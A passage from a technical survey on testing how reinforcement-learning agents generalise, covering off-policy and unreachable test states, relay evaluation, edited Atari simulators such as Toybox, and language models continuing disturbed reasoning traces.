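The definitions so far assume that a perfect policy for the training contexts is at least the right thing to learn. Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, dispute this. A limited set of training contexts is compatible with many different environments, and the agent cannot know which of them it will face in the test. Part of the problem is hidden from it even if the screen shows the complete state. In technical terms, the problem becomes *partially observable*. The agent should then aim for

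$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the training evidence and $P(M \mid D)$ is the probability of environment $M$ given that evidence. The policy that achieves this may differ from the one that does best in the training contexts.

Their illustration is a game in which the agent has to name what a picture shows and keeps guessing until it is right. Suppose the agent loses one point for each wrong guess and gets at most 20 guesses. It sees an unfamiliar picture, and the training evidence suggests a coat with probability 0.6 and a shirt with probability 0.4.

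| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always guess "coat" | 8 |
| Guess "coat" or "shirt" at random each time | about 1 |
| Guess "coat" first, then "shirt" | 0.4 |

The first policy scores badly because, four times in ten, the agent makes 20 wrong guesses in a row. With 1,000 guesses allowed, it would lose 400 points on average. Training does not correct this, because an agent that has learned the label of every training picture never needs a second guess. Ghosh and colleagues found that a DQN trained on such a game repeats the same wrong label on new pictures. They also proved that a policy which is optimal in the training contexts can do arbitrarily badly in the test. Ordinary supervised learning avoids this problem because the model guesses only once, and the most probable label is the best single guess.

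The tester still measures return in unseen contexts, but this view gives a different account of what a good agent would do. It also affects how to interpret a failure. An agent that fails in a new context may have recognised what was on the screen reasonably well but learned a policy that cannot recover from a mistake.

### Treating a context as a start state

Testing on held-out contexts seems quite different from sorting states by reachability. Weltevrede and colleagues connect the two, using Four Rooms as an example. A context there consists of the agent's starting position and direction, the position of the goal and the positions of the doorways. The argument has five steps:

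1. Assume that the agent's observation contains everything that affects the next reward and the next state. The image in Four Rooms meets this condition because it shows the agent, the doorways and the goal. It does not show where the agent started, but that has no effect on what happens next.
2. The context cannot change during an episode, so any part of it that matters must already be visible in the first observation.
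3. Treat each observation as a state. A single transition function and a single reward function now cover every level, because two levels that work differently also look different.
4. The context now only determines the start state. Training on a set of contexts means drawing start states from the distribution below, and testing on a held-out context means starting the agent somewhere new.

$$p_{\text{train}}(s_0) = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{train}}|} \sum_{c \in C_{\text{train}}} p(s_0 \mid c)$$

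5. If some policy can reach the new start state from a training start, the context is *reachable*. Otherwise it is *unreachable*.

Held-out contexts can thus test very different abilities. Weltevrede and colleagues made reachable test contexts for Four Rooms by moving and turning the agent within the training levels, and unreachable ones by choosing new doorway layouts. An agent can pass in the reachable contexts by memorising the right action in every reachable state. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that such an agent can still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones. If a published generalisation gap doesn't separate the two kinds of context, readers can't tell how much of the test an agent could have solved by memorisation.

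An unreachable context can still come from the training distribution. Weltevrede and colleagues draw their Four Rooms training contexts and unreachable test contexts from the same distribution, so a test layout is unreachable only because the 200 training levels did not happen to include it. The Amidar agents always trained from a single start, so any other start is outside their training distribution. This makes the Amidar test harder in one respect, because the agent has never seen a game begin differently, whereas the Four Rooms agent could learn from its 200 levels that layouts vary. Good results in unreachable Four Rooms contexts are therefore weak evidence about a case like Amidar. The setting of *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) is a closer match, because the agent has to generalise from a single context to others outside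 the training distribution.

Whether the states in a new CoinRun level are unreachable depends on whether "state" means the complete state of the simulator or what the agent observes. *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) describes all newly generated CoinRun levels as having unreachable states. That is reasonable for the complete state, which includes the whole layout. But the agent sees only the part of the level around it, so two different levels can look the same at the start. Bertoin and Rachelson note that two levels may also share a section, such as the ending, where the agent may see exactly what it saw in training.

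Hidden differences in the rules break the condition more seriously. Some variants in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* reverse the effects of the agent's actions, so the same observation can require opposite actions. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends making the context explicit during training, which would restore the condition. However, a label for reversed controls is of little use to an agent that has never trained with them.

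### One coloured segment under each definition

Suppose an Amidar agent collects a reward of 50 from its normal start, but only 5 when one distant segment is already coloured. The rules have not changed and 87 segments remain, so a good player could do nearly as well.

| Definition | Is this a failure to generalise? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the training environment | No | The test never uses the altered start |
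| State partition (Witty and colleagues) | Yes, of extrapolation | No policy can colour the segment before the game begins |
| Generalisation gap, with the normal start as the only context | No | The training and test sets are identical, so the gap is 0 |
| Generalisation gap, with the altered start as the test context | Yes | The gap is 45 |
| Held-out contexts from the training distribution, as in CoinRun | Not covered | That distribution contains only the normal start |
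| Atari variants (Farebrother and colleagues) | Only if a built-in variant starts this way | The game's designers decide what varies |
| Generalisation within one environment (Bertoin and Rachelson) | Yes | The rules are the same and the state is new |
| Robustness to changed rules | No | The rules are the same |
| Return under uncertainty (Ghosh and colleagues) | Yes, if the training evidence leaves such a start possible | The agent has no good policy for a case it might face |
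| Unreachable contexts (Weltevrede and colleagues) | Yes by definition, but outside the setting they study | The start is outside the training distribution, and play can lead back to reachable states |

The two rows on the generalisation gap use the same formula but give opposite answers, because the formula needs a list of contexts and the tester decides whether that list includes which segments are coloured at the start. Averaging can also hide the failure. Suppose the test set contains 88 altered starts, one for each segment, and the agent scores 49 from all but the one where it fails. Its average is then 48.5 and the gap is 1.5, close to the gap of 1 it would have had without the failure. The definition of extrapolation does not use an average, so the one failure still counts.

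This case falls outside the setting that Weltevrede and colleagues study because the gorilla can cover the segment later and return to a familiar board. Witty and colleagues accept such returns in their extrapolation tests. The agent's failure is more striking because it only had to find its way back to familiar states.

The argument about uncertainty is also a reason to check whether the agent fails by repeating one useless move, like the picture-naming agent that keeps guessing "coat". If so, trying a different move might be enough for the agent to succeed, even if its value estimates for the altered board were poor.

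### Matching the definition to the claim

Some claims are only about reliability. If an operator wants to hand control to an agent halfway through a task, the agent has to cope with situations that other players create, so off-policy states are the right test. The operator doesn't care whether the agent succeeds by memory or by generalising. But the tester needs to choose states from which success is still possible, as Lan and colleagues do with their "controllable" states.

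A claim that the agent has learned how a game works needs to be tested in unreachable states where the game's rules stay the same. Preferably, these states are created by a change that cannot be undone through play, such as removing an enemy.

Held-out contexts from the training distribution are the natural test of whether an agent will handle new levels of the same kind. The report should give the test return first, then the generalisation gap and the number of training contexts, since results from an agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels and one trained on 16,000 support very different claims. Where the observation shows everything that matters, the tester should also report results for reachable and unreachable contexts separately. These results don't show how the agent would perform if it were moved to an unusual position in a level it was trained on.

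Testing whether an agent will keep working when conditions change requires changing the rules of the environment. Robustness should be judged by the agent's worst result across the changed environments, because a good average can hide one in which it fails completely. A low score may only mean that the changed environment is harder, so it also helps to train a second agent directly in each one and compare their scores.

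## Testing an agent from off-policy states

To put an agent in an off-policy state, a tester needs another policy that reaches states the agent's own policy does not. Witty and colleagues group the sources of such policies into random disturbances, human players and other trained agents. Random disturbances take almost no time to produce, while another agent may take days to train. With any of these sources, the new state may still be one the agent usually reaches, the game may already be lost, or the agent may have visited the state while exploring in training.

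### Idle opening moves

In the simplest procedure, the tester makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps between 0 and 30, called *no-ops*, and then lets it play. In Amidar, the gorilla would stand still while the enemies followed their fixed schedule, so the agent would meet them in different places.

There are only 31 possible openings. If the game and the agent are otherwise deterministic, a thousand evaluation episodes contain at most 31 different games. *Go-Explore* (2019), which trains networks on the best routes an exploration algorithm found, collects at least five scores for each of the 31 openings instead of choosing openings at random.

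Machado and colleagues point out that idle openings have no effect in Freeway. They add that a memorising algorithm such as the Brute still performs well under this procedure, because everything after the opening remains predictable. If the agent also trained with random idle openings, the delayed starts are among its normal start states, so the test measures only repetition.

### Sticky actions

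Machado and colleagues recommend *sticky actions*, the random repetition that ruined the Brute's scores, because it disturbs the agent throughout the episode. If the agent chooses action $a_t$ at step $t$, the action that the emulator carries out is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

The usual value of $\varsigma$ is 0.25. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance of a delay of exactly $k$ frames is $\varsigma^k(1-\varsigma)$, which gives 75 per cent for no delay, 19 per cent for one frame and 5 per cent for two. Atari agents typically choose an action once every four frames, but the emulator applies the rule at every frame, so the chance that a choice never takes effect is only about 0.4 per cent ($0.25^4$).

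The agent can still choose a different action during a delay. In Q\*bert, where the player loses a life by jumping off a pyramid, an agent can stop pressing before it lands on the edge and will probably be safe. If the game instead delayed each action by a random period, the old action would continue whatever the agent did. Replacing some actions with random ones is also harsher, because a single random move at the edge can be fatal.

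Sticky actions require only a small software change, but the results can be hard to interpret. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for training agents, compares learning curves for DQN and Rainbow, a stronger successor, with and without sticky actions. Sticky actions usually lowered both agents' scores, but Rainbow stayed ahead. The agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so at least part of the drop probably comes from having less control over the game rather than from unfamiliar states.

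Sticky actions test an agent in off-policy states only if it trained without them. Machado and colleagues recommend using them in training as well as evaluation, but the states that an agent regularly reaches because of them are then on-policy. They also reproduce a 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone that ran this kind of test across 61 games. Networks that had learned to memorise did much worse under several kinds of mild randomness. Networks that had trained with some randomness were less affected, although they scored lower in the deterministic games.

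Many researchers kept using idle openings after this recommendation. *First return, then explore* (2020), a follow-up to the Go-Explore work, therefore tests its agents with both sticky actions and idle openings, in case the openings add difficulty that sticky actions don't.

### Random actions in mid-episode

A disturbance that ends before scoring begins leaves the agent in full control for the part that counts. Witty and colleagues describe such a procedure under the name *k off-policy actions*:

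1. Let the agent play from a normal start for a chosen number of steps.
2. Take $k$ random actions in its place.
3. Return control to the agent and record the reward it collects from then on.

Making random moves works in large environments and requires only access to the controls, but the moves tend to cancel out. After 16 random steps left or right along a corridor, a player is on average only about three steps from where it began. In Amidar, the enemies keep moving, so the state is strictly new even if the gorilla ends up where it started, but the agent has in effect only been idle for a few steps. The tester should therefore record how the state differs from those in the agent's own run, for example in the gorilla's position or in which segments are coloured.

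The episode may also end before the $k$ actions are complete, for example if the gorilla walks into an enemy. Discarding these attempts biases the sample towards safer parts of the game, so the report should include the number discarded. Some of the remaining states will already be lost because an enemy is too close to avoid.

The choice of $k$ also affects how likely the agent is to have seen the state before. A DQN takes 10 per cent of its actions at random for most of training. With five possible actions, it makes one particular wrong move at a given point with probability 0.02. If it had always followed the same route, it would have tried that move about once in 50 episodes, a particular pair of wrong moves once in 2,500, and a particular run of three once in 125,000. A test with $k=1$ therefore mostly revisits familiar states. A larger $k$ makes an earlier visit much less likely but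 increases the risk that the state is lost. Interrupting the agent well into an episode also helps, because the mostly random early phase of training may have covered many positions near the start.

### Human starts

Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a test that starts the agent from states in recorded human play. For each of 49 Atari games, they picked 100 random states from a professional player's games and started the agent from each one. The agent played until the game ended or 30 minutes had passed, including the human's playing time, and only the points the agent won itself counted. They scaled the scores so that an agent that acts at random gets 0 and a professional gets 100.

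DQN's score on this scale was lower from human starts than after idle openings in 43 of the 49 games. In Amidar it fell from 44 to 8. The results varied widely between games, as these examples show:

| Game | Points, idle openings | Points, human starts | Scaled score, idle openings | Scaled score, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.3 | 25.8 | 102 | 101 |
| Breakout | 401 | 304 | 1,327 | 1,149 |
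| Tutankham | 187 | 32 | 112 | 16 |
| Zaxxon | 4,977 | 831 | 54 | 4 |
| Assault | 3,359 | 3,332 | 246 | 685 |

In Assault, the agent won almost the same number of points in both tests, but its scaled score nearly tripled. The professional's score, which sets the top of the scale, was 1,496 in the first test and 629 in the second. A tester should therefore publish the raw scores and the human comparison scores as well as the percentages.

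In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) give DQN's median across the 49 games as 93.5 per cent of the professional's level after idle openings and 47.5 per cent from human starts. But games with idle openings lasted at most 5 minutes and games from human starts up to 30, so the difference between the medians does not isolate the effect of the new starts. The same paper introduces Double DQN, which reduces the overestimates that a Q-network tends to make by using one network to choose the best next action and another to value it. Its medians were 114.7 per cent after idle openings and 88.4 per cent from human starts. Van Hasselt and colleagues take its good results from human starts as a sign that it generalises appropriately and does not exploit determinism.

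A good score from human starts rules out an agent that only replays a single list of presses memorised from the normal start, but it doesn't show that the agent can cope with states it has never seen. Nair and colleagues also tested Gorila, a version of DQN in which 100 copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. It beat ordinary DQN in 31 games after idle openings and in 41 from human starts. They suggest that Gorila may generalise better because it sees many more states in training. If so, some of its advantage may come from having already visited states like those in the test.

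The procedure requires a skilled player, a version of the game that people can play, and a way to save and restore its state. The choice of starting points can distort the results. A full game of Pong allows 21 points, but Machado and colleagues note that an agent that starts late in the game cannot reach this total, so scores from different starts are not comparable. Witty and colleagues warn that human players may also pursue novelty or entertainment instead of points, and so reach states that matter little for the task.

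Human starts are unsuitable for testing agents that trained from them, unless the tester uses separate recordings. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started training episodes from saved points in human play because their agents rarely found any reward in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye through exploration alone. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) proposes similar training for agents that work with people, using states from games between two humans. It also warns that play between a human and an agent may lead to quite different states, so the training could make agents robust to the wrong states. A test that uses human starts could likewise measure robustness to the wrong states.

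### Agent swaps and relay evaluation

Another trained agent can take the human's place. The tester stops this second agent in the middle of an episode and gives control to the agent under test, a method Witty and colleagues call an *agent swap*. It can supply as many states as the tester wants, but someone has to train the second agent, and the two agents must play differently. If they start in the same state, their first few states may well be identical, so it is safer to swap them later in the episode.

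Lan and colleagues apply this idea on a large scale in what they call *relay evaluation*. They refer to the agents that supply the states as "strangers", because each trained independently of the agent under test. They use only controllable states. Formally, a state $s$ is controllable if some run of length $T$ has a high return, passes through $s$ at step $t$, and satisfies

$$t \leq T - L$$

where $L$ is the number of steps that the tested agent has to complete. The last condition ensures that a run through $s$ has already lasted another $L$ steps. The definition doesn't say how high the return must be, so the tester has to set a threshold.

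Lan and colleagues used four simulated robots: Humanoid, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 in total. The algorithms were PPO, a variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in what the agent observes, and two off-policy methods, SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (twin delayed DDPG). SAC also rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied.

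Each agent supplied states for the others as follows:

1. It completed 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps.
2. Lan and colleagues kept the 100 runs with the highest returns.
3. They sampled five states from each of these runs, leaving at least 500 steps to go.
4. The tested agent took over from each state and had to continue for 500 steps.

The agent failed if the simulator ended the run early, usually because the robot had fallen over. For comparison, Lan and colleagues measured how often the strangers failed when they continued from their own states. The table gives failure rates for agents that took over from strangers trained with the same algorithm, with the strangers' own failure rates in brackets.

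| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Robust PPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% (0.92%) | 60.5% (0.62%) | 81.6% (3.9%) | 77.0% (0.12%) |
| Walker2d | 26.9% (0.78%) | 36.9% (0.31%) | 70.1% (0.00%) | 76.2% (0.64%) |
| Hopper | 32.6% (0.37%) | 19.8% (0.53%) | 56.5% (0.85%) | 39.5% (0.01%) |
| Ant | 2.7% (0.63%) | 10.0% (1.11%) | 3.5% (1.03%) | 3.8% (1.26%) |

The low reference failure rates show that few of the states were unrecoverable, yet PPO agents on Humanoid failed in about four out of five of them. States from agents trained with a different algorithm were sometimes harder, and TD3 agents on Humanoid failed in 96.2 per cent of the states supplied by the robust PPO variant. On Ant, failure rates stayed between 2.3 and 10.0 per cent for every pair of algorithms, probably because a four-legged robot is easier to keep upright.

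Individual agents varied widely around these averages. For SAC on Humanoid, the average failure rate was 38.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 33.9 points. The choice of strangers also affects the result. When Lan and colleagues varied the SAC training settings at random and used the ten best of 40 agents as strangers, SAC's failure rate on Humanoid fell to 16.6 per cent. They suggest that some of these strangers ran more slowly, which made it easier to take over from them. A relay result therefore applies to a particular group of strangers, and a tester should report how those strangers were trained and how well they perform.

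The high failure rates do not come from an overly strict definition of failure. In another test, Lan and colleagues let SAC agents on Humanoid continue after the simulator would normally have stopped them, and counted a failure only if the return over 500 steps was below 1,500. Successful runs earned more than 2,700. The agents still failed in 32.5 per cent of states from other SAC agents and 83.0 per cent of those from the robust PPO variant.

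### Why the robots fall

Lan and colleagues watched the simulations and saw that each agent usually kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the stranger's posture to its own without losing balance. The timing of the failures fits this explanation. With SAC on Humanoid, 21.1 per cent of runs failed within 50 steps of the handover, 30.7 per cent within 100, and 38.0 per cent within the full 500.

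The posture explanation is based on observation and was not tested by changing posture alone. Speed may also matter, as the results with slower strangers suggest. An agent that has only run in its own posture may also rely on correlations that hold only in that posture, which is a case of *policy confounding*.

SAC's *critic*, the network that estimates action values, gives some warning of a failure. The table shows the average value it estimates for the action the agent would take next. The unfamiliar states come from SAC strangers.

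| Robot | States where the agent failed | States where it succeeded | The agent's own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 103 | 305 | 590 |
| Walker2d | 298 | 394 | 522 |
| Hopper | 337 | 355 | 363 |

The critic's value estimates are lower for states from which the agent went on to fail, especially on Humanoid. But the Humanoid averages have standard deviations of 136 and 182, so the two groups overlap too much for a single estimate to predict the outcome reliably. The critic probably also undervalues unfamiliar states that the agent can handle. When SAC agents succeeded on Humanoid, they earned almost as much reward as the strangers did from the same states, yet the critic valued these states only about half as highly as the agent's own states.

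### Training from the agent's old states

One remedy is to start some training episodes from states that other agents have visited. Lan and colleagues did this for about 90 per cent of a SAC agent's episodes. With states from one extra agent, the failure rate on Humanoid rose from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent, perhaps because the agent overfitted to that one way of running. With states from eight, the rate fell to 11.4 per cent, and 16 brought no further improvement. Training 16 extra agents also makes the process take about 17 times as long.

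Their main proposal, *self-trajectory augmentation*, uses the agent's own earlier states instead. These are varied because the agent behaves differently as it learns. The method has four steps:

1. About one episode in ten begins from the normal start and can run for the full 1,000 steps. The others begin from a stored state and last 100 steps.
2. After each episode, the method scores every state by the reward collected in the next 50 steps and stores those that score well compared with other recent states. This is a quick check that the state was probably controllable.
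3. To begin an episode from a stored state, it draws five candidates at random, leaving out any whose scores have become too low as the agent improved.
4. It picks the candidate to which the critic gives the lowest value, because the agent is likely to find that state hardest.

The agents trained for three million steps, the same as ordinary SAC agents.

| Robot | Strangers | Ordinary SAC | Trained from 16 other agents' states | Trained from its own old states |
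|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Humanoid | Robust PPO variant | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d | SAC | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | SAC | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

The method did not reduce the agents' average returns from the normal start. The failure rate on Humanoid was 5.8 per cent when the method chose difficult stored states to train from, and 19.7 per cent when it picked them at random. Ordinary SAC agents that kept all their old data in an unlimited replay buffer still failed 34.1 per cent of the time, so agents seem to benefit from acting again in their old states, and not just from learning from a record of them.

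The results for Walker2d and Hopper are somewhat optimistic. Lan and colleagues compared several values for the threshold in step 3 using relay tests, then reported results with different values for different robots. With the Humanoid value, the failure rates against SAC strangers would have been 9.6 per cent on Walker2d and 14.1 per cent on Hopper, still well below those of ordinary SAC.

On a two-dimensional map, the retrained agent's stored states were more varied than those of any one agent, but they left many areas of the strangers' states uncovered. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had become more general and had not simply visited the test states in training. The map is inconclusive because it compresses hundreds of measurements into two.

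### Language models that continue a disturbed trace

Recent language models often write out long reasoning, known as a *trace*, before they answer a question. Everything a model writes becomes part of its input, so the question and the trace so far are comparable to a state, and the next piece of text to an action. Li and Goyal's *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026) tested how well 15 models with publicly available weights and 1.5 to 32 billion parameters continue from traces they would not have written themselves.

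Their test of *recoverability* interrupts a model in the middle of a correct solution:

1. Choose a question that the model can answer correctly by itself.
2. Cut off its trace at the start, or after 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of its length.
3. Add the words "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different question.
4. Let the model continue, and check its answer to the original question.

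The main comparison in mathematics used questions that all 15 models had answered correctly on each of eight attempts. After the disturbance, the models answered correctly 74.9 per cent of the time on average. In coding, the average for 14 of the models was 59.1 per cent.

A model's benchmark score was a poor predictor of how well it would recover. The table shows seven of the models in order of average score on five mathematics benchmarks. "Distilled" means the model learned to imitate traces from a stronger model.

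| Model | Main reasoning training | Benchmark average | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled | 59.2% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distilled | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| LIMO-32B | Fine-tuned on 817 worked examples | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 72.3% | 69.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 81.0% | 71.8% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% | 33.4% |

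Li and Goyal conclude that stronger models are often more fragile. But across all 15 models, the rank correlation between benchmark score and recovery is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The figures are therefore better evidence that benchmarks don't predict recovery than that strong models generally recover badly.

Some failures may come from confusion about which question to answer. Disturbances at the start did the most damage, and R1-Qwen-32B recovered from only 21.0 per cent of them. Models usually begin by restating the question, and a disturbance at that point replaces the restatement with reasoning about something else. When Li and Goyal kept the model's original first paragraph, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate from these disturbances rose to 74.5 per cent. AM-Thinking-32B's overall average rose from 33.4 to 57.1 per cent, so it remained fragile even with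 the restatement.

Inserting text closely resembles relay evaluation in some respects. Both tests change the starting point, keep the task the same, and find failures that an ordinary score does not reveal. The inserted text also counts as off-policy, because some policy could have written it. But the stranger's state in relay evaluation comes from a successful run, while the inserted reasoning is about the wrong question.

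In another test, closer to the one with robots, they gave each model the first part of a correct trace from a stronger model, on problems that it could already solve every time. All 15 models then succeeded between 98.1 and 99.7 per cent of the time. In the robot test, SAC agents on Humanoid failed in more than a third of states. A likely reason for the difference is that a language model can ignore the partial trace and start again from the question, while a robot that is already tipping over cannot start again. A correct partial trace may also make the problem easier.

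Ten of the 15 models learned to reason only by imitating worked solutions, so their results are not evidence about what reinforcement learning produces. To examine the effect of training separately, Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from three teachers. The students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, despite similar benchmark scores. Further training with reinforcement learning then raised these students' recovery scores by 15.3 to 28.9 per cent, but their benchmark scores by only 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that reinforcement learning helps because the model encounters its own failed attempts and earns reward when it recovers from them. Training a robot from its old states similarly gives it the practice it needs outside its usual successful runs.

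Success after a handover may also come from what the first model has already done. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate this from the second model's own ability by giving weaker models increasingly long parts of a stronger model's trace, then either making them answer at once or letting them continue reasoning. They used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Among models that had to answer at once, 94.5 per cent of first successes came at or after the point where the correct answer appeared in the trace. When models could continue reasoning, 88.1 per cent of first successes came before that point.

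These models were therefore doing more than copying the answer. But some of the early successes must be on problems they could have solved alone, since they answered between 16 and 46 per cent of the AIME problems correctly without help. To exclude such problems, Li and Goyal ran a further test using only problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts. Given part of a stronger model's correct trace, no model solved more than 9.2 per cent of the mathematics problems used to compare models. An agent swap needs a similar control. The tester should count only the reward earned after the handover, as Nair and colleagues did with human starts, and check how much reward an agent acting at random would collect from the same state.

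## Building unreachable states in an editable simulator

A human player or a second agent can supply off-policy states, but a tester has to create unreachable states by editing the game, because no sequence of moves leads to them. In Amidar, for example, the gorilla leaves a coloured trail wherever it goes, so it cannot colour a distant segment without also colouring a path to it.

Building unreachable states requires access to the game's *latent state*, the variables from which the simulator draws the screen. The agent sees only pixels, but the simulator stores the positions of the gorilla and each enemy, and which segments are coloured. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of the latent state with the rest held fixed.

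### The procedure

The method that Witty and colleagues propose comes down to five steps:

1. List the latent variables, such as the position of each character and the colour of each segment.
2. Choose a change that could plausibly occur where the agent will be used. For a self-driving car, this might be a newly paved road.
3. Make that change and leave every other variable as it was.
4. Check that the result is a valid state of the game.
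5. Let the agent play on from there, and compare the result with a run from the unedited state.

If the game has random elements, both runs in step 5 should use the same random seed, so that they don't also differ by chance. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a protocol for simulated robots that copies the simulator at a chosen state and tries different actions in the copies, all with the same seed.

The check in step 4 is easier if someone has already defined which values are allowed. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) simulates a robot that builds shapes from blocks, and users can edit almost anything, from the position of a block to gravity. An edit is valid only if the new value lies within a range declared in advance. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some edits in this simulator lead to tasks that no agent can solve,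 so even a valid state may be unsolvable.

Edits are safest before play begins, which is when Witty and colleagues made them. A Q-network's input includes the last four frames, so just after a mid-game edit it receives a mix of old and new frames, and the gorilla seems to leap across the maze. The agent may then fail because of the leap rather than its new position. This problem lasts longer for agents with a longer memory, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* against editing the game repeatedly while such an agent plays.

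### Intervenidar and its five edits

Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, called Intervenidar, because testers cannot conveniently access the latent state of the Atari original. A user can choose which of the 88 line segments are coloured at any moment, add or remove segments, put the gorilla and the enemies anywhere, and change how the enemies move without editing the source code.

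They distinguish *existential* interventions, which add or remove an entity such as an enemy, from *parameterised* ones, which change a property of an entity already in the game, such as an enemy's position. Their experiments used five edits, all made before the first move.

| Edit | Kind | Size | Why play cannot produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies removed | Existential | One to four of the five, at random | No action removes an enemy for good |
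| Enemy shifted | Parameterised | One enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | The enemies follow a fixed timetable, so one never gets ahead of the others |
| Segment added | Existential | One vertical segment in a random place | No action builds new track |
| Segments filled | Parameterised | One to four segments that do not touch each other | Every segment is uncoloured when the game opens |
| Player moved | Parameterised | A random free tile, with at least one tile between the gorilla and any enemy | The gorilla always opens the game in the same place |

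Witty and colleagues chose these sizes to represent small changes from the original game. It is fair to call the filled segments a small change, since they make up less than 5 per cent of the maze, but less fair to describe removing four of the five enemies that way.

The edits also differ in how many distinct tests they provide. There are only 30 ways to remove between one and four enemies, and 100 ways to shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps. Filling up to four segments allows as many as 2.4 million combinations, before excluding those with touching segments. As with idle openings, repeated runs from the same start add no information if the agent's policy is fixed.

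### Toybox

*TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) extended this approach to rewritten versions of the Atari games Amidar, Breakout and Space Invaders. A tester can pause a game at any point, export its state as readable text, change a value and resume. Toybox stores values that may change between frames separately from those that normally stay fixed for a whole episode.

Foley and colleagues use it for *acceptance tests*, a term from software engineering for checks that a product does what its users require. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They tested two agents trained with PPO, one for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. Each trial allowed one life and four minutes of game time, and they ran 30 trials in each condition:

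- *Launch angle.* They launched the ball at different angles all around the circle. Both agents coped with most of them, though their scores varied widely. They scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no player could have done better, because the ball then bounces from side to side for ever.
- *Last brick.* They removed every brick but one and timed how long the agent took to hit it. Some bricks took about 20 steps and others about 400, with no obvious pattern.
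- *Tunnel.* They cleared all but one brick from a column. An agent that knows the value of tunnels should quickly finish the job, since a ball that gets above the wall knocks out many bricks in a row. Instead, each agent kept hitting the ball to its favourite part of the wall, whichever column was nearly open.

The tunnel test bears on a well-known claim by Mnih and colleagues that their Breakout agent learned to dig a tunnel round the side of the wall. Others later wrote of agents "aiming" at tunnels. Foley and colleagues rejected that description for their own two agents, which were not Q-networks. They could not have determined this from an ordinary score, because an agent that always hits the same column will eventually open a tunnel there.

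*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) includes a test for Space Invaders, in which the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. The test removed two shields to see whether the agent would spend more time under the remaining one. The agent kept to the same places as before.

They also found that moving an enemy in Amidar may not last. If the simulator looks up each enemy's position in a timetable, an enemy that the tester moves will jump back to its scheduled place on the next step, and the test will measure almost nothing. To prevent this, the tester has to change the enemy's place in the timetable as well as its position on the board. A tester should always watch a few frames after an edit to confirm that it has held.

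A rewritten game is never an exact copy, and Tosch and colleagues had no source code for the originals, so they compared how agents performed in the two versions. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms, and the algorithms ranked in roughly the same order in both versions. This is good evidence that Toybox is about as hard to learn as the original, but not that an agent trained on one version will play the other equally well. An agent trained on the Atari original should therefore play the unedited Toybox game before an edited one, so that the tester does not mistake the effect of slightly different graphics for the effect of the edit.

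Toybox is fast enough for large tests. On a laptop, its version of Amidar ran at about 250,000 frames per second, compared with 61,000 for the Atari emulator. But the software is now dated. Its repository lists only Python 3.6 and 3.7 as confirmed to work.

### Editing the console's memory

Rewriting a game takes a lot of work, and for most Atari games nobody has done it. The alternative is to run the original program in an emulator and change its memory. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and according to *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), these must hold the complete internal state of a game. However, some cartridges contained extra memory, and *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) adds that the position of the paddle is also part of the state in games played with a paddle controller.

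The difficulty is finding out what each byte means. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) identified and checked the important variables for 22 games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) used similar maps from bytes to variables to edit the games. In Freeway, for example, bytes 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and setting them all to the same number makes the cars drive in line.

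A cell may hold only a copy of the value the game uses. In Pong, a simple tennis game, cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but if the tester changes cell 50, the game overwrites the new value one step later without using it.

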